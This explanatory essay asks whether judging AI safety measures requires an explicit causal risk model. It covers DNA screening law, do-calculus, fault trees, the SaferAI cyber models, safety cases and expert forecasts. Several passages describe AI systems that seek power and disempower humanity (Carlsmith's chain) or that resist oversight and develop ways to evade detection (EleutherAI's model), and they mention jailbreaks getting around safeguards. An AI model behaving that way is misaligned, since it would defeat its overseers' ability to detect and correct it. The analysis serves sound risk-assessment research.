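# Whether evaluating AI safety interventions requires an explicit causal model of AI risk

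## What it means to evaluate a safety intervention, and what a causal model of risk is

An AI safety intervention is a measure meant to lower the risk from artificial intelligence, such as a safeguard in a chatbot, a law, a research programme or a grant. Evaluating one means judging how it affects the chance or severity of harm. Companies, legislators and funders routinely make such judgements, but researchers disagree about what a sound one requires. Some think the evaluator has to write out how the harm would happen and identify the step the measure changes. Others think forecasts, experiments or general decision rules are enough.

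Would a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA lower the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic? The worry is that an AI system could coach someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. That person would still need the DNA. Biologists buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and suppliers that screen their orders check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of such a duty, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

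Answering the question means comparing a world with the duty to an otherwise identical world without it, only one of which will ever exist. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

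Ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence that the law had worked, so waiting to see would not settle whether these experts are right. The probability of ten such years is about 96% if the annual risk is 0.4%, and still about 88% if it is 1.25%.

An evaluator also has to describe what would happen without the measure. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. The effect of that law is its difference from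 a world that already has the funding rule and in which some suppliers screen voluntarily. An evaluator who compared it with a world without screening would credit the law with screening that would happen anyway. The law may also have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access requirements could spread screening to other countries through economic incentives.

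### The effect of a measure

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the effect of a measure on the probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe | do(measure)) − P(catastrophe | do(no measure)).

A negative result means the measure lowers the risk. When the size of the harm can vary, expected harm replaces probability.

The "do" operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, illustrate this with a garden sprinkler, where the season influences both the rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither from the fact that it is running. Formally, do(X = x) replaces the rule that normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves every other rule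 in the system unchanged.

Laws resemble the sprinkler because legislatures pass them in response to circumstances. Galles and Pearl mention that higher taxes may accompany a recession because officials raised taxes in response to the same indicators that predicted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible futures are alarming, with AI systems giving attackers a great deal of help, and half are calm. Suppose also that the screening law halves the risk of an epidemic in both kinds of future, and that legislators pass it in 90% of the alarming futures but 10% of the calm ones.

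| | Yearly risk in alarming futures | Yearly risk in calm futures | Average over the futures where legislators make this choice | Average after imposing this choice on every future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the law | 1% | 0.1% | 0.91% | 0.55% |
| Without the law | 2% | 0.2% | 0.38% | 1.10% |

An observer who compared futures with and without the law would find more than twice the risk where the law exists, and might conclude that screening is dangerous. The "do" comparison gives the right answer, a reduction of 0.55 percentage points. The two comparisons differ because the alarm is a common cause of the law and the higher risk.

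If the observer can measure the alarm, the standard remedy is to compare futures with the same level of alarm, with and without the intervention, and then average the differences. If this common cause is hidden, whether observation can still yield the effect depends on how the variables are causally related. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), inferring the effects of interventions from observations requires assumptions about causal structure. Those assumptions need not be written down, though, and assigning the intervention at random replaces many of them. So the definition of an effect does not by itself settle whether an evaluator needs a written model.

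The Forecasting Research Institute worded its findings as risks "conditional on" safeguards and screening. A respondent could interpret this as asking them to imagine the measures imposed on an otherwise unchanged world. Another could treat the measures as evidence about the world, and reason that governments that have passed such a law are probably more careful in other respects too. Only the first interpretation, the "do" reading, gives the effect of the measures themselves.

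### Forms of a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both building scenarios that lead from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. A somewhat broader definition is more useful for comparing the different views. Here, an explicit risk model is a written account, with or without numbers, of the steps from source to harm, detailed enough to show which step an intervention changes.

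The simplest causal model of risk is a premise chain, a list of conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. The best-known example for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns a catastrophe brought about by 2070 by what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

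| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 0.80 | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 0.40 | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 0.65 | 14% |
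| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The six probabilities can be multiplied even though the premises are related, because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. The product, about 5%, is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that reason, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. These figures are uncertain, because low-end and high-end inputs gave results from roughly 1% to 40%, and reviewers gave very different numbers. A shorter version with three premises (0.65, 0.35 and 0.20) also came out at about 5%, but Carlsmith doubted that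 this did much to guard against bias, having already got used to the six-premise version.

Carlsmith expressly left aside what could lower the risk, but the chain shows which probability a measure would change. If better monitoring of deployed systems cut the fourth probability from 0.65 to 0.50 and changed nothing else, the product would fall from 5.1% to about 4.0%.

A fault tree can show several routes to the catastrophe, whereas a chain shows only one. The analyst starts from the harmful event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND gates (all the causes are necessary) and OR gates (any one is enough). For example, the harmful event might be that an attacker obtains the DNA of a dangerous virus. An OR gate then joins three branches: the attacker buys from a supplier that does not screen orders; the attacker buys from one that does AND the screen misses the order; or the attacker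 prints the DNA on a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA inside a laboratory. Requiring every supplier to screen closes the first branch, but how much this reduces the risk depends on how easily the attacker can use the other two.

In an event tree, the analyst works forward from an initiating event, asking at each point whether a safeguard succeeds or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous order reaches a supplier. The screen flags it with a probability of 0.9, and the supplier refuses a flagged order with a probability of 0.8. The order ships if the screen misses it (0.1) or if the supplier lets a flagged order through (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), so 28% of such orders ship. The first large-scale use of fault and event trees was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, on American nuclear power, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,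 2026).

A Bayesian network is more general. It consists of variables, arrows between them, and for each variable a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The invented example of the screening law is a network of three variables, with arrows from alarm to law, from alarm to epidemic and from law to epidemic. The probability of any combination is a product:

P(alarm, law, epidemic) = P(alarm) × P(law | alarm) × P(epidemic | alarm, law).

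If the arrows stand for causes, then imposing the law means erasing the arrow from alarm to law and dropping the middle factor, which gives the last column of the table. Networks of this kind also let an analyst update the estimates as evidence comes in. But a standard network cannot contain a loop, so it handles feedback badly. The tables also grow quickly with the number of causes, and an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows.

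Influence diagrams add decisions to such a network. In the example, the law would become a choice instead of an uncertain event, and another node would represent what the decision-maker cares about, such as deaths. The arrows do not always stand for causes, as *Agent Incentives* (2021) points out, so the analyst has to stipulate that they do. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) combines a fault tree with influence diagrams to show where several interventions, such as review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI itself, would act on the path to a catastrophe.

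Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which form of model suits which AI risk. When two groups model the same scenario in different forms, even comparing their results is hard.

### How explicit a model is

A model's form matters less to the dispute than how much of the model is written down. At one extreme, the evaluator gives a judgement without stating any model. The experts' epidemic forecasts come close to this, because the survey asked for the overall risk in each scenario and not for the probability of each step. Respondents must still have had some idea of how an epidemic would start, but readers can't tell from the forecasts what it was.

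A story about how harm could occur is more explicit. For example, a novice with an AI coach orders fragments of DNA from a careless supplier, an order the law would have stopped. The story shows readers which step the law changes, but not how likely the story is or how many others there are. According to Jackson and colleagues, much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is still at this stage, and its scenarios are hard to use for prioritizing mitigations.

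The next kind of causal model is a diagram without numbers. Barrett and Baum left their model unquantified because so many of its parameters were highly uncertain. Convergence Analysis, a research group, published diagrams of the route from risky research to existential catastrophe, with an arrow from each type of intervention to the step it targets. The diagrams also include routes that skip steps, such as a laboratory accident that needs no deliberate release, so readers can see which interventions would miss part of the risk.

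A quantified model gives every part a number or a range. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, breaks bioterrorism into stages with six parameters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Each quantity is a range, and a computer samples from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's chain into an interactive influence diagram of roughly 150 parts, in which readers can replace any of the probabilities with their own.

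Writing down a causal model makes its errors easier to criticise, but does not by itself make the model more accurate. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn against giving numbers extra weight merely because they look precise.

### Direction, ranking and size

How explicit a causal model an evaluator needs may depend on the question. People who ask whether an intervention "works" can mean at least three things: whether it lowers or raises risk, whether it lowers risk more than another intervention would, or how much it lowers risk.

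An evaluator can sometimes tell whether a measure raises or lowers risk without knowing any probabilities. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013) replaces a network's probability tables with the direction of each influence. An arrow to a yes-or-no event gets a plus if an increase in the cause never makes the event less likely, whatever the state of the other causes, and a minus if it never makes the event more likely. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) adds a question mark for an influence whose sign is ambiguous. If every path from a measure to the catastrophe lowers the risk, the measure lowers the risk overall. If one path lowers it and another raises it, the evaluator needs at least a rough idea of magnitudes to know the overall direction. Barrett and Baum give the example of enhancing human abilities, which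 might help people keep up with AI, but enhanced humans might also build an unsafe superintelligence.

Evaluators can also sometimes rank interventions without estimating the underlying risk. A requirement for all DNA suppliers to screen orders covers every order that a requirement tied to federal funding would cover, and more. If screening never does harm, the broader requirement lowers the risk of an epidemic at least as much. Comparing a screening law with better safeguards in AI models is harder, because neither includes everything the other does. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 0.4% doesn't help with this comparison, because it is for a world with both.

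Claims about the size of an effect are the most demanding. An evaluator needs to know the size to weigh a measure against its cost, or to check whether the remaining risk is below a limit. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ranking safety devices could not show that an aircraft meets this rule. For AI, Jackson and colleagues judge that existing risk assessment methods cannot yet support a quantitative evaluation of mitigations, so most claims about size currently rest on judgement.

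There are three main positions on how to evaluate interventions given these difficulties. The first, held by Touzet and colleagues, is that evaluators need to start with an explicit model that lays out the pathways from source to harm and attaches estimates to them. The second is that evaluators can judge effects directly, by forecasting the risk with and without a measure or by testing the measure in experiments, rather than breaking the risk into steps. The third is to leave the choice of model open and prefer measures that help under many different models, such as strengthening a defence against several kinds of catastrophe.

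## The case for requiring an explicit risk model

The case for building a risk model first starts with how leading AI developers choose their safeguards. They typically follow if-then rules: if tests show that an AI system has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, the company adds a certain set of protections. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that this procedure doesn't include measuring risk. The company therefore can't know how much its protections lower the risk, or whether they lower it enough.

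Their paper is one of three that SaferAI, a nonprofit working on AI risk management, released in December 2025. The other two are by Touzet and colleagues, who set out the general argument for risk models, and Murray and colleagues, who describe a method for building them.

### From capability to harm

A dangerous capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk, Touzet and colleagues argue. A test score is something to feed into a risk model, and it is a mistake to treat it as the result. They cite a simple formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that shows what a score leaves out:

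P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

A capability test gives evidence about only the first factor. Suppose two AI systems answer questions about viruses equally well, but one developer serves only laboratories it has vetted, while the other lets anyone download the system. The chances of misuse differ even though the test scores are the same. Because vetting customers doesn't change the score, an evaluator who looked only at capability tests would conclude that vetting does nothing.

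Touzet and colleagues consider an estimate of the probability of harm incomplete if it is made without modeling the steps that lead to the harm. The biosecurity experts made such an estimate when they put the risk of an epidemic at 0.4% with safeguards and DNA screening in place. Following the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, Touzet and colleagues hold that people need a coherent account of how a harm occurs before they can judge how likely it is. Without one, they add, analysts tend to quantify whatever is easy to measure, which may not be what matters most. A reader who thinks 0.4% is too low also can't point to the step they dispute, as a critic of an explicit model could.

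Scenarios without estimates have the opposite weakness, because funders can't use them to settle trade-offs. Barrett and Baum's fault tree shows where several interventions would act, but gives a funder no reason to choose one over another. Suppose one measure blocks ten routes to a catastrophe and another blocks only one, which carries 80% of the risk. The second measure is much better, but a diagram without numbers would make the first look better.

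Numbers also make a model easier to correct, because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could be reconciled with almost any result. If modellers instead predict that AI will increase the yearly damage from some kind of attack tenfold, and the damage then stays flat, they have to revise some part of the model.

Jackson and colleagues judged in September 2026 that existing methods can't support a quantitative evaluation of mitigations, and the gap between capability and harm was only one of their reasons. Analysts often build scenarios and make estimates in separate projects, so the estimates aren't tied to the steps that matter. Most methods are also poor at representing attackers and defenders who adapt to each other. Finally, a model that suits one question may not suit another. Comparing mitigations requires a model that accurately represents the pathways through which they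 reduce risk, while checking whether a system has crossed a risk limit requires one that clearly represents what happens near the limit.

Four of the eleven authors are from SaferAI, so this is not independent support. The judgement is also about the shortcomings of existing methods, and it doesn't follow that a detailed risk model would do better. Participants at the workshop behind the report doubted that more complex models were worthwhile when the data were so poor.

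The modellers' best evidence that risk models are useful comes from other industries. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and they attribute part of the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to risk modelling. The analogy is imperfect because engineers design a reactor part by part and can list most of the ways each part could fail, while AI developers train systems whose inner workings they only partly understand. Jackson and colleagues say the classical methods fit AI poorly without significant adaptation. All five industries also require some protections regardless of the calculated probability of an accident, and Touzet and colleagues want the same for the worst harms from AI. Such a rule still needs a scenario that specifies what the system must withstand, but not a probability.

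In Measure 3.3 of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union already asks developers of the most advanced models to carry out "systemic risk modelling" with state-of-the-art methods. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not define the state of the art, and experts do not agree on what it is. Touzet and colleagues would go further. In the system they sketch, regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

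### Six steps from scenario to estimate

Murray and colleagues offer a six-step method that could serve this purpose, and the cyber paper applies it to nine kinds of attack.

The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow about 560 combinations. They discarded the unrealistic ones, favoured those with a long history, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker. The remaining nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

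Next they break each scenario into the method's four main parameters: attackers, attempts, success and damage. The probability of success gets the most detail. For this the modellers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1).

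An attacker can sometimes complete a step in more than one way. If phishing gets the attacker in with probability 0.3, exploiting a software flaw does so with probability 0.2, and the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

The third step is to estimate a baseline value for every parameter, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. The modellers base these estimates on historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews them. To test the review, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

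There are hardly any data on how much AI helps real attacks succeed, so the fourth step is to find a measurable indicator. The cyber paper uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, but the modellers used them even for steps such as phishing. This is an example of the habit Touzet and colleagues criticise, choosing what to measure based on which measurements are available.

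In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI changes each parameter. The modellers show them a benchmark task and ask what value the parameter would have if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI system could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, a plausible range and a degree of confidence in that range, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. The work is slow, and a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of AI ability. Nine of the 43 experts the modellers approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

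Finally, a computer combines the estimates by sampling from the ranges. In each round it takes all the values from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves the correlations between an expert's estimates, since someone who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one step may well expect the same at others.

### Where a safeguard enters the calculation

A safeguard can act on any of the four main parameters. The following invented example concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. None of its numbers or measures come from the SaferAI papers.

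| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | A measure that acts here | Value with the measure | Yearly damage with AI and the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 100 | 120 | Police break up some groups | 90 | $45 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | AI companies close accounts that automate attacks | 20 | $48 million |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | Companies fix software flaws sooner | 6% | $45 million |
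| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | Companies keep offline copies of their files | $150,000 | $36 million |

Multiplying the four parameters gives expected damage of $20 million a year without AI and $60 million with it. Each measure in the table changes only one parameter, and offline copies perform best.

The model replaces the vague question of whether a safeguard works with the narrower question of which parameter it changes and by how much. Finding out whether offline copies really cut the damage from $250,000 to $150,000 still takes an experiment, historical data or another expert's judgement.

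Modeling safeguards inside an AI system, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, requires an extra parameter. Murray and colleagues propose using the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the system's abilities. In the example, if that probability were 50%, expected damage would be $40 million, halfway between the two worlds. Halving the whole $60 million would be wrong because it would credit the safeguard with preventing attacks that criminals can carry out without AI.

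A measure may also affect several parameters at once. If companies fixed software flaws sooner, attacks would fail more often, and some groups might give up. At a success rate of 6%, having 110 groups instead of 120 would reduce the damage from $45 million to about $41 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not yet connect the number of attackers with the probability of success. A model like theirs could therefore underestimate the benefit of a defence that deters attackers as well as stopping them.

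### Results of the cyber models

The cyber paper compares the baseline with two levels of AI ability. The first represents the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The second represents a system that can do every task in both benchmarks. AI has advanced so much since October 2025 that the second level is probably closer to today's systems.

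In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a system that could do every task. These results are weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the modellers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help.

The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell below the baseline. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. Claude, which made the estimates, reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. It also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which removed some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The second explanation has nothing to do with AI-assisted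 hacking, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

No single parameter explained the increases across the scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Among the tactics, AI tended to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code there, and causing the final disruption, such as locking the victim's files. The modellers found no clear signs that AI lets ransomware criminals move on to bigger targets, and the signs were mixed for attacks on infrastructure.

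They suggest that defenders use results like these to decide where to concentrate. That advice needs care, because the step where AI helps attackers most may not be the step where a defence would do most good. To divide up an increase in damage, the modellers use a formula that in the simplest case reduces to

share of a parameter = log(value with AI ÷ value without AI) ÷ log(damage with AI ÷ damage without AI).

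In the invented example, the rise in the probability of success accounts for about 43% of the increase in risk and the rise in damage per success for about 20%, yet the best measure in the table acts on damage. When risk is a product of several parameters, halving any one of them halves the total, whether or not AI had raised it. Defenders should therefore look for the parameter they can reduce most for their money, which the modellers' formula doesn't identify.

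None of the nine models includes a mitigation. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and left out AI companies' safeguards because determined attackers can currently get around most of them. They say both could be added. But the fullest attempt to carry out the programme does not yet show how much a mitigation reduces risk, which its authors say only risk measurement can reveal.

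The estimates are shaky. On the one scenario that both humans and Claude assessed, their probabilities were on average within 6% of each other, but Claude's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with setting priorities. Errors in size may not change the priorities, since, as Jackson and colleagues observe, two models could disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank three interventions in the same order.

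### A model of control over AI development

The SaferAI models are static, so they can't show how a small failure of oversight might lead to a larger one. *Dynamical models of ai governability*, published in 2026 by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, is about that kind of feedback in a future where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

The model divides this work into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce AI systems that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that resist oversight. Each pool reproduces itself, and by default the two do so equally well. But developers and cooperative AI systems also produce some uncooperative labour by mistake, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Two further variables together determine how much uncooperative behaviour people can see and correct. One is the stock of tools for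 detecting and fixing misbehaviour, which humans and cooperative AI build up. The other is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice, which grows as uncooperative AI works on evasion and as AI development becomes more complex. If oversight falls behind, fewer AI systems help to improve it, and it falls further behind.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of AI labour. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls this line somewhat arbitrary. It also calculated what would bring the share just below the line. Any one of three changes would be enough:

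- leakage at half the estimated rate;
- uncooperative systems that reproduce about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones;
- detection and repair three to six times as effective as assumed.

EleutherAI concludes that current investment in safety is much too low. People now use intuition to compare policies such as spending more on safety, slowing down AI development or relying on legal liability. EleutherAI's shorter companion piece, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, argues that each policy could be expressed as a change in the parameters of a risk model of this sort, so that analysts could estimate its effect.

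The three changes above show how large an effect a policy would need to have, which is useful to anyone designing one. But an analyst would need evidence from outside the model to know whether a particular budget would make detection three times as effective. EleutherAI notes that detection could turn out better than assumed either because people invest more or because the problem is easier than it looks. The group also compares its model with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and also concludes that if leakage is as high as the scenario implies, only a large slowdown would restore cooperative behaviour. This policy conclusion depends on a rate of leakage that nobody knows.

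The claim about underinvestment is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. EleutherAI calibrated the model as if all AI misbehaviour reproduced itself in later systems. It accepts that this is not true today but expects the assumption to become more accurate. If only a fraction of misbehaviour ever spreads this way, the uncooperative pool stays small, and the case for more investment would need a different justification. EleutherAI also warns against reading the model as a prediction of one likely future. There is some support for the model's prediction that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same AI system than older audits did, but anyone who thinks audits are improving would expect that even without the model.

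The exercise is more convincing as a guide to what to investigate. In the model, leakage and the ability of uncooperative systems to reproduce matter more than the ability to evade detection, which gives researchers a reason to measure those two first. A verbal debate about whether AI will outwit its overseers might not have given them that reason.

### The objection from safety cases

Developers can already justify particular safeguards without a full risk model by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that is good at programming. It claims that criminals will not be able to use the system to write working malware, and divides this into smaller claims: the system refuses such requests, skilled testers failed to get around the refusals, and the company quickly closes the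 accounts of people who try. The company gives evidence for each claim and also looks for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their safety frameworks. If such an argument is sound, requiring a model of every route to harm seems excessive.

Touzet and colleagues reply that safety cases neither cover all the scenarios nor estimate how likely and severe the harms are. People writing a safety case look for the least evidence that would credibly show the system to be safe, rather than for every way it could fail. They also often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. In the example, "criminals will not get around the refusals" becomes "our testers did not get around them". Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warns that people arguing for safety tend to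 notice the evidence in their favour, and that a persuasive argument can hide failures nobody has examined. Touzet and colleagues would keep safety cases and use risk models to supply part of the evidence.

The reply is convincing about the size of an effect. A safety case supports a conclusion about what happens with the safeguards in place, while their effect is the difference between that and what would happen without them. If the AI system in the example were too weak to help criminals even without its safeguards, the company could make an excellent safety case even though the safeguards contributed nothing.

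The argument is less convincing about likelihood. Some safety cases contain estimates, and Touzet and colleagues themselves mention one, proposed by Clymer and colleagues, that combines evidence about threats and safeguards into a quantitative estimate of risk. They note that in a quantified safety case, high confidence in the main claim requires very high confidence in every smaller claim. But they concede that risk models have much the same problem, because an exact total is only as certain as the estimates it combines.

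The complaint about coverage also applies to the modellers. Murray and colleagues had to narrow their scenarios so much to make them credible that they can't estimate total risk. Standard methods include a term for routes to success that a model leaves out, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. A risk model may be a better tool for finding missing scenarios, but no one has yet produced one that covers them all.

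Not every decision requires a model that covers every risk scenario. A company deciding whether to keep a filter on hacking requests needs to consider only the scenarios that the filter affects, including any it makes worse, such as attacks that succeed because the filter also refused to help a defender. Some safety cases already describe such scenarios in detail. For example, a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system is unable to assist cyberattacks breaks the claim down by attacker, method and target. That is close to an explicit risk model in the broad sense, a written account that shows which step a measure changes. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring a comprehensive, quantified model before anyone may judge a safeguard, but not against the more modest requirement that evaluators write down the route to harm that the safeguard is supposed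 to block.

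## The case for judging effects directly, without breaking the risk into parts

Some evaluators think they don't even need a written account of how the harm would happen. They would ask well-informed people how likely the harm is with and without a safety measure, and take the difference. Those people don't have to list the steps leading to the harm or estimate them one by one.

Hardly anyone who judges effects directly rejects written models altogether. Luca Righetti wrote *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built its six-parameter model, and also co-authored the largest survey of direct forecasts on the same subject. The position worth defending is therefore only that a written model is one aid among several, and that an evaluator who does without one has not necessarily made a mistake.

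The best argument for judging effects directly is that people know more than they can put into a diagram. A virologist who has spent years trying to grow viruses knows how often experiments fail for reasons that no protocol mentions, and has some sense of how much a chatbot's advice would help. The virologist can use that knowledge to estimate the overall risk, even if they couldn't turn it into a table of probabilities.

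A direct question also covers routes that nobody has listed. Righetti models only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic from them at 0.15% without further help from AI. People who estimate the risk of any human-caused epidemic can also allow for larger organisations and unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, set the term for unlisted routes to zero.

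Forecasters can allow for side effects too. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people may attempt them. Murray and colleagues have yet to build this link into their models, but Righetti included it by doubling the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. No data showed that the share would double, so this was a direct judgement about one parameter. Every risk model contains parameters like this, which someone estimated whole because they couldn't usefully break them down further. To some extent, then, the two sides disagree only about how far to break the risk down.

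The argument's weakness is that a judge who could take all this into account may not have done so, and readers can't tell from the final number.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The survey that Righetti co-wrote is the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. According to the institute, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

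Experts and superforecasters first estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some ability. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

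When respondents assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, safeguards and DNA screening together lowered their median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. When the question assumed 10% of non-experts instead, the two measures also brought the median back close to its starting point.

These safeguards were stricter than the label "AI safeguards and DNA screening" suggests. Companies would have to keep their most advanced models on their own servers instead of releasing them for download, and protect them against jailbreaks. All major economies, not only the United States, would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is therefore a forecast for a much larger package than the bills now before Congress.

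Subtracting one median from the other suggests that the package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. But such a subtraction can be misleading, as a hypothetical panel of three judges shows.

| | Risk without the measures | Risk with the measures | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Judge B | 1.25% | 0.1% | 1.15 |
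| Judge C | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| Median of the column | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The medians of the first two columns differ by 0.85 points, as in the real survey, even though two of the three judges think the measures do almost nothing. To find the typical opinion about an effect, an evaluator has to calculate each person's difference and then take the median of those differences.

The estimate also applies only if half of non-experts can make influenza. Someone who thought this had a 10% chance of being true in 2028, and that the package would otherwise do nothing, would expect the package to lower the risk by only 0.085 points. So a direct forecast of an effect in one scenario still has to be combined with a forecast of how likely that scenario is, and the experts did badly at the second task. Most respondents expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model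 had done so by April 2025, as the institute reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

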